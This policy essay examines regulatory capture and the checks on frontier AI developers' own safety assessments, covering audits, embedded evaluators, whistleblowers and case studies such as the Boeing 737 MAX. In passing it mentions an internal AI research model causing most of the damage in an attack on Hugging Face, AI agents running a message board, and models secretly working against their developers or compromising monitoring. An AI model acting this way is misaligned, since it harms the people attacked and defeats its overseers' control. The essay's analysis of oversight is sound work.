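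The other terms in the condition are easier to change. A legislature can make favours harder to provide, for example by restricting the jobs officials may take after leaving the regulator. It can also reduce what the firm loses from an unwelcome finding, or give another body the means to discover the same thing, so that one agency's silence is worth less to the firm. The figures below are illustrative.

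| Arrangement | Firm's gain from silence | Cost of a dollar of favours | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $100 million | $2 | $50 million |
| Strict limits on jobs and gifts | $100 million | $5 | $20 million |
| A bad finding delays only the dangerous functions | $20 million | $2 | $10 million |
| A second body would reveal the danger four times in five | $20 million | $2 | $10 million |
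| All three changes | $4 million | $5 | $800,000 |

Even $800,000 is several times a senior federal salary, but an official's professional reputation and fear of prosecution might cover much of the difference.

Laffont and Tirole put the most emphasis on reducing what a firm can gain by influencing its regulator. In their model, Congress does this by offering a firm that appears to have high costs a contract that reimburses more of its expenses. A low-cost firm then gains less by pretending to have high costs, but a firm whose costs really are high has less reason to cut them. Frontier AI presents a similar trade-off. If the law attaches mild consequences to a bad finding, a developer has less reason to influence the regulator, but the law also does less to stop a dangerous model.

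Their companion paper, Laffont (1989), in *The politics of government decision making*, makes the case for a second source of information. In the paper, a public hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change a rule proposed by a regulator that may have sided with the industry. How much this helps depends on how effective the watchdogs are. Watchdogs for frontier models would need access to the evidence.

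The model fits voluntary testing less well, because early access to an unreleased model is extremely valuable to a government testing institute but may cost the developer almost nothing. If a dollar's worth of favours cost the developer only 50 cents, the reward in the original case would have to be $200 million. The developer can't expand this favour without limit, as it could a cash payment, but it can threaten to withdraw access, and the institute has little reason to exist without models to test.

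### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture behind almost every regulatory failure and seldom check whether it occurred. Under their definition, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A regulator is therefore not captured if it makes a bad decision through ignorance, or if it helps an industry because voters want it to.

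In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. To prove capture, a historian would have to show what the commission decided and why.

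The evidence for capture is even weaker in another well-known case. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, although later writers had assumed that existing stations arranged the decision to keep out competitors. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

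A regulator can rely on an industry's information without being captured. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators have to get specialised information from the firms. Their decisions may appear to favour industry even when they are trying to serve the public, and the result may still be better than a ban or no regulation. Frontier AI closely fits this description. An AI office that mostly accepts what developers tell it may be captured, or it may be making the best decisions it can with the information it has.

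A claim of capture also requires some standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims that elected legislators wrote into the statute. This works well for an agency that fails to enforce its law, but less well if companies have influenced the statute itself, because the standard then reflects their influence. This limitation matters for frontier AI because much of the lobbying concerns what the statutes will say.

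Capture can also be partial. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose a law brings benefits of $10 billion at a cost of $4 billion. If industry influence wastes $2 billion of the benefit, the law is still worth having and legislators should repair it. If it wastes $7 billion, they should repeal the law or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare, so signs of influence in an AI law are not enough alone to justify abolishing it.

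### How self-assessment opens the door

A developer that assesses itself has influence over the regulator even without lobbying, because it selects the evidence. If it reports 30 failed break-ins with basic tools but omits a trial with better ones, even an honest official may conclude that the model is safe. In a policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, von Knebel warns that the shortage of expertise in government creates conditions for this kind of "informational capture".

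Developers also devise many of the tests and thresholds, and these can become official standards. California now requires large developers to write the kind of frameworks that the companies invented, and to explain how they take account of industry practice. This can be sensible, since the companies had the most experience. But a regulator that adopts a threshold the leading companies already meet makes their current conduct the legal standard without having asked whether it is safe enough.

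Companies also gain influence over regulators through the job market. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, who observed that an officer who controls contractors too strictly may damage his chances of a second career in the industry. The harm occurs while the official is still in government, so a record of who later joined which company would show only part of it. Hiring from companies is the quickest way for an agency to acquire expertise, but people hired this way may bring their old employer's assumptions with them. James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which regulators sincerely come to believe that what suits the industry serves the public.

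Finally, a company that grants access voluntarily can take it away. A government institute that needs an invitation to test the next model may be tempted to soften its report, even if the company makes no threat, because it knows that a harsh report could end its access. Concern about future invitations similarly affected some of METR's wording on the Hugging Face attack.

### Seventeen interviews

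Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked experts which of these routes mattered in practice. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which were most relevant to AI.

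| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
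| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Agenda-setting included the argument that regulation would hand victory to China. A form closer to self-assessment was the use of voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which interviewees thought were establishing what legislators would regard as normal. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they produce the statistics and know far more about them. Another common concern was that academics may be less independent than legislators assume, because many depend on companies for research money and computing power.

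Some interviewees did not consider the movement of staff between government and industry a major problem yet, but others expected it to grow once there were AI rules to enforce and companies wanted to hire the people who had written them. No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe happened in finance.

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They mainly worried about weak rules or none. Their answers are better evidence of how companies might influence policy than of how much influence they have. The sample was small, the researchers found some interviewees through referrals from people they knew, and a channel of influence mentioned in 15 interviews may still change few decisions. The interviews also took place before California, New York or the EU had a frontier AI law in force.

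Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage instead. They defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around the EU's negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were attempts to influence the public narrative, such as claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. The result is a useful list of tactics. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, a company's argument against a rule amounts to capture only if it changes policy for the worse, which the count does not measure.

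### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a fuller test, because investigators have reconstructed what Boeing's own assessors knew and what the regulator was never told. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled.

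The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but the law allows it to delegate much of the work to manufacturers. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees examined parts of the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. The FAA kept most of the work for its own engineers at first, but delegated more as certification went on.

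The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

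In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and made it more powerful. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of their training report. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes, but it did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

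In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the one employee prosecutors put on trial. The House committee also blamed the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight, and found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

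In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing in-house assessors who responded reported undue pressure. But in January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary considered the system of delegation effective and recommended improving it rather than abolishing it.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical or novel design feature, it must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act also protects manufacturers' employees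 who report safety violations. An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who act for the FAA to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and redundancies.

Only part of this story is capture. Boeing concealed the pilot test from the FAA, so the agency could not have been protecting the company from its consequences. The FAA managers who overruled their own engineers are a much better example of capture, because the agency had the relevant expertise and set it aside in Boeing's favour. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, Boeing usually had no need to buy the FAA's silence, because delegation had already put much of the information in the hands of Boeing employees.

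Frontier AI regulators start from a weaker position than the FAA. Boeing's assessors applied detailed federal standards, and the FAA could refuse to certify the plane. In California, a developer's assessors apply the company's own thresholds, and no official has to approve a model's release. But the state has not declared the model safe, so customers have less reason to assume that it is.

### Lobbying, elections and the White House accord

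Companies can also lobby earlier, while legislators are still deciding which duties to impose. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission.

AI developers, their executives and their investors have since put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million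 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

This spending is good evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require, but weaker evidence of effect, because a legislator who votes against a bill may have opposed it anyway. Developers are also paying for opposite policy results.

Developers also divided over California's SB 53. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against it and said they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*. The bill passed, but it followed the governor's veto of a stricter one, and a task force he appointed had emphasized transparency more than penalties. Opponents of regulation may therefore have lost the vote and still avoided the duties they disliked most. Calling that capture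 would require evidence that the companies' pressure changed the outcome and that the stricter bill would have served the public better.

Company support for a bill is just as hard to interpret. AI companies have backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside verifiers and auditors of AI. A developer might support such bills because a credible outsider would help it win customers' trust. It might also support them because it expects to choose an undemanding verifier and cite its certificate to argue against stricter laws. The final text and the companies' proposed amendments would be better evidence of their motives than their endorsements, especially any amendment on who selects the verifier or what legal protection a certificate brings.

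The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to what Wei's interviewees feared. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies may well keep their promises, and an external auditor would go beyond what SB 53 requires. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and both companies and officials can cite it against proposals for a binding law.

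Even so, the accord does not prove that the companies captured the White House. The president's AI Action Plan had already called in 2025 for a halt to state AI regulation, so he may have agreed with the companies. The accord would look more like capture if the companies had offered it in return for officials dropping a binding rule they thought necessary.

### What happened to CAISI

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The ban on publishing CAISI's assessments followed in June.

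CAISI also had little influence on the year's largest decisions about frontier models. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable apparently only days after CAISI had tested the model. The outcome depended much more on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. No law requires them to consider CAISI's findings.

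An administration that silences its experts could be exercising political control rather than acting as a captured regulator. It may distrust the experts or want to control the message. Export controls hurt Anthropic, and a captured government would not normally punish one of the industry's leading firms. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees changed how the regulator acted, beyond any influence from mining companies.

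Some developers may still have benefited. Business leaders were among those with access to the president, and an official pressed for more industry-friendly terms while the administration was negotiating with Anthropic. Evidence that a company had asked for the assessments to stop would make capture much more plausible. Laffont and Tirole also show that groups with opposing aims can both gain from an agency's silence. In their example, a company wants to hide its costs to keep its profits, and an environmental group wants them hidden because Congress will then order less production, which reduces pollution. Similarly, a White House that wants no bad news about American AI and a developer that wants no bad news about its own model can both prefer an agency's silence without coordinating.

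Under either explanation, the immediate result is that the public, without CAISI's reports, has to rely more on what developers publish about themselves. But the remedies differ. A statute that gave CAISI a fixed role and a duty to publish might reduce interference from the White House, while limits on lobbying and later employment would not.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

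Critics of AI regulation often make the opposite charge, that the largest companies want strict rules because smaller ones cannot afford to comply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes how established firms can raise their rivals' costs and so gain market share or pricing power. Safety campaigners may unintentionally help these firms by persuading legislators that new controls are necessary and leaving industry experts to settle the details.

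In other industries, rules that do some good have also favoured large companies over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can bear that expense more easily than a small innovator. The banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

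The main reply for frontier AI is that the $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms the heaviest duties in California and New York. Training a frontier model also costs so much that compliance costs are a minor obstacle by comparison. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews.

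*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory protection in recent decades. It expects at least as much pressure from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. These groups might capture a regulator and use it to keep AI out of their professions.

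The revenue threshold only partly removes the concern. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.025% for one with $20 billion, so the burden falls most heavily on medium-sized challengers. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk depend on the model, not the company's revenue, so they can apply to smaller developers.

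A company may also support a rule that adds little work because the company already complies. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic had already published a framework when it supported SB 53, so it probably had less to do to comply than a developer without one. But Anthropic may also have believed that the law would make the public safer. Its motive matters less than whether the duty's benefits justify the burden, and a requirement to publish safety tests is not harmful just because one company can easily meet it.

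### Telling capture from cooperation

Regulators need to talk to developers, and some of the developers' requests will be reasonable. Suppose a company asks an AI office to drop a test, saying that it gives misleading results, and the office agrees. The company might be right. An investigator trying to find out whether the office gave in would want to know what the office's own specialists had recommended, whether anyone repeated the test, and whether the office would have accepted the same argument from a rival or a critic.

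Disagreements between a regulator's technical staff and a company are a better guide to capture than the number of decisions that favour the industry, since a developer with a safe model should get favourable decisions. If managers regularly side with the company without giving a technical reason, as FAA managers did in the cases that the House committee criticised, capture becomes a serious possibility. The record looks more like cooperation if managers side with the company only sometimes and explain why the staff were wrong.

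How a regulator responds to unwelcome evidence also helps show whether it has been captured. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions when it found their incident reports insufficient, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI after months of dealing with the company. A captured regulator would have had good reason to avoid both actions, though neither proves that the officials are right or free from influence.

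These comparisons depend on records that agencies may not keep. An AI office could log every substantial disagreement with a developer, including its staff's recommendation, the company's objection, the final decision and the reasons for it. An inspector general or a legislative committee could then look for patterns in these decisions without waiting for a disaster, even if security concerns or trade secrets kept the log from the public.

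## What can check a developer's own assessment?

A regulator's staff can disagree with a developer only if they have evidence that the developer did not select. They can test the model themselves, or use the work of outside auditors, evaluators inside the company, whistleblowers and critics of the developer's published reports. Penalties for false statements instead give the company a reason to be accurate. No single check is enough, and several work badly if the developer controls who does the checking.

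### Experts in government

A government expert can check an assessment without repeating all of it. For the model that failed all 30 break-ins, an official could provide better tools and run ten more attempts. One success would show that the earlier failures were misleading. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits American government experts with finding flaws after the company gave them early access.

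This check needs skilled staff, access to the model and the freedom to report what they find. CAISI has skilled staff but little money, its access is voluntary, and since June 2026 it has not been free to publish its findings.

New York is trying to solve the staffing problem by using a university. The research centre at Binghamton University that The Paypers described will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. A university may find it easier than a state office to attract AI researchers, and it can read a published framework without the developer's permission. But a framework contains only the company's plans. The centre would need test results and logs to judge whether a model is safe, and New York's law requires developers to file only summaries.

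### What an outside audit can find

Private auditors could do some of the work that governments lack the staff for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get some of this work. These authors stand to gain from more auditing, although they are open about what audits miss.

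Their main warning is that an auditor can be right about the system examined and still be wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines a well-controlled public model while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes the settings after the audit, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
- Several parts are safe separately but dangerous when the company combines them.
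- The public product is secure, but the training systems or stored weights are not.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first of these. An audit limited to GPT-5.6 Sol could have been accurate and still missed the internal research model that did most of the damage. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing power and how managers make decisions.

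They define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit justifies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; anything concealed | $300,000–$600,000 |
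| **2, moderate** | Several months; safety cases, sample logs, incident records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| **3, high** | Several years; full access to models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed large training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
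| **4, very high** | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example also ran the break-in test with better tools, saw the model succeed, and left that trial out of its report. A first-level auditor would run some tests of its own but otherwise rely mostly on what the company said, so it might or might not discover the ability. A second-level auditor would read logs and try to reproduce some of the company's results, so it would have a good chance of finding the missing trial. But even a second-level auditor might miss it if the company had deleted the logs and told its staff to say nothing.

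Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. Both levels assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor, so they are better suited to catching mistakes like those of 2026, such as the unguarded connection in Anthropic's tests, than to catching fraud. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only if investment began soon.

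Cost is a weak objection to these audits, because even the smallest of California's large developers could easily afford a $1 million audit.

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for the audits.

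The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in July, before the final amendments. Under that version, a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for testing whether an AI system meets state law's requirements, and an advanced standard for testing whether it substantially exceeds them and follows the best current practice. The state could designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations, which would apply the advanced standard. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest.

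The July version did not require developers to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a developer liable. A company that expected a bad result could therefore avoid the test. A certificate could still matter if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses such as defence and health.

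Illinois made audits compulsory. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year and provide any material reasonably necessary for the work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any material departures from it, with the reasons and recommendations for improvement;
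- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties;
- the audit's methods, the information examined, and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read it, and the developer must publish a summary.

This audit covers only compliance, so a company could still pass after raising its own threshold just before a release. An auditor asked to judge the framework's adequacy could also question the new threshold. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, both to check compliance and to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

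### Licensed private regulators

The idea of verification organisations resembles an older proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and regulation, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), they argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. They propose that governments license private firms to do much of the regulating.

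The government first decides what outcome it wants, then licenses several private regulators. Each developer must buy the services of one. That regulator works out the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the required outcome and can withdraw their licences if they fail.

Suppose a model's safeguards must let through no more than one dangerous request in 10,000. One regulator might require human reviewers, while another might develop a better automatic filter. If both methods reach the target, developers will prefer the cheaper one. This competition gives regulators a reason to improve their methods that a government department with a fixed rulebook may not have.

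Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient regulator, or lead private regulators to help their clients hide failures from the government. The market therefore needs enough regulators and clients that no company can control its own regulator, and the government must be able to measure results and punish regulators that cheat.

Frontier AI makes both conditions hard to meet. Khan counted about five frontier developers in the United States. A private regulator that served all five for equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left. Nobody can measure success by counting catastrophes, because they are too rare. The government would have to choose a substitute, such as the failure rate of a filter, and make sure it stayed relevant as models changed. Regulatory markets could save officials from devising every test, but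 the government would still need experts to judge the results.

### When companies choose their auditors

An evaluator can come under pressure even if it takes no money. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies keep working with them.

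Some of the pressure on outside evaluators comes from their contracts. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received versions of the model with and without safeguards and could read its unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot tell whether it changed the wording.

#### The Gujarat experiment

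In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much auditors' findings changed when the audited company no longer chose and paid the auditor. They worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

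The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half stayed in the existing system as a comparison group. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so a factory could no longer reward or punish its auditor.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random.
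4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Results under the old system were largely fictional. Auditors in the comparison group reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put a false reading to make a factory pass.

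Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from finding more honest auditors.

The factories also reduced their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) But the worst polluters made the largest cuts, and they were the factories the regulator was most likely to punish once it had accurate readings.

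Re-checking even a small share of readings can discourage repeated lying. If inspectors re-check one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies a single reading has an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check of it. If the auditor falsifies ten, the chance that none of them is re-checked falls to about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. It is weaker evidence about which change matters most, because random assignment, common payment and re-checks all began together. AI audits would also be harder to re-check. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers, but two competent testers may disagree about whether a model has helped a novice "significantly".

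Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR depends on developers for access rather than fees, so paying it from a common pool would not remove that dependence. A law would also have to give the assigned auditor a right of access to the models, logs and staff it needs, so that a developer could not respond to a critical report by refusing access the next time.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months and can follow a model through training, whereas an ordinary auditor visits, asks for documents and leaves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

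Negotiations over publication were difficult. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible and announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object publicly without revealing what was removed.

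Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer. Accenture's staff may do careful work, but the company could lose much more than its audit fee if it upsets Anthropic.

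OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI said the four firms would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms of the agreements vary a great deal.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
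|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and can redact confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR** | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
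| **Transluce** | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| **Goodfire** | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can at least know that a gap exists.

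The arrangements may still produce valuable findings. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer, which outsiders could hardly investigate from a finished product. But the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a regulator would probably want to know before most of what the projects do examine.

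Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its promise. Its agreement with METR is still voluntary, and the company has yet to show whether it will accept damaging findings as readily as it accepted the evaluators.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about things that auditors didn't think to ask about. If one of the OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 had told a regulator, officials could have asked about it while there was still time to stop the tests.

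California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

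These protections may not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, although other employment laws may help. The listed recipients also don't include independent evaluators, so an employee who reports a problem to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the Attorney General.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators at OpenAI will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

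Evidence from whistleblowers varies in quality. They may misunderstand what they saw, and officials must be able to check a claim without revealing who made it. Brundage and colleagues treat protected channels for employees and rewards for reporting concealment as one way to catch companies that withhold information from auditors. With an anonymous report that a company had not disclosed a training run, for example, an auditor would know which computing records to demand.

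### Publication and penalties

Publication allows people whom the developer did not choose to criticise its reasoning, and works best when specialists read the documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. The review showed that readers should place less confidence in the company's claim, although it did not prove that the risk was high.

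Few readers could have made that criticism, and they cannot assess what the company leaves out. Some details should also stay secret because they would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in a frontier developer. Someone who can interpret the full evidence has to see it, even if the public sees only a summary.

Penalising a company for false statements about its tests requires different evidence. A prosecutor has to show what the company said, what was true, and often what its managers knew or should have known. Managers who announced that a model was safe after seeing only the 30 failed trials might be able to rely on California's good-faith exemption, but that defence would be much weaker if an email showed that they also knew about the successful one.

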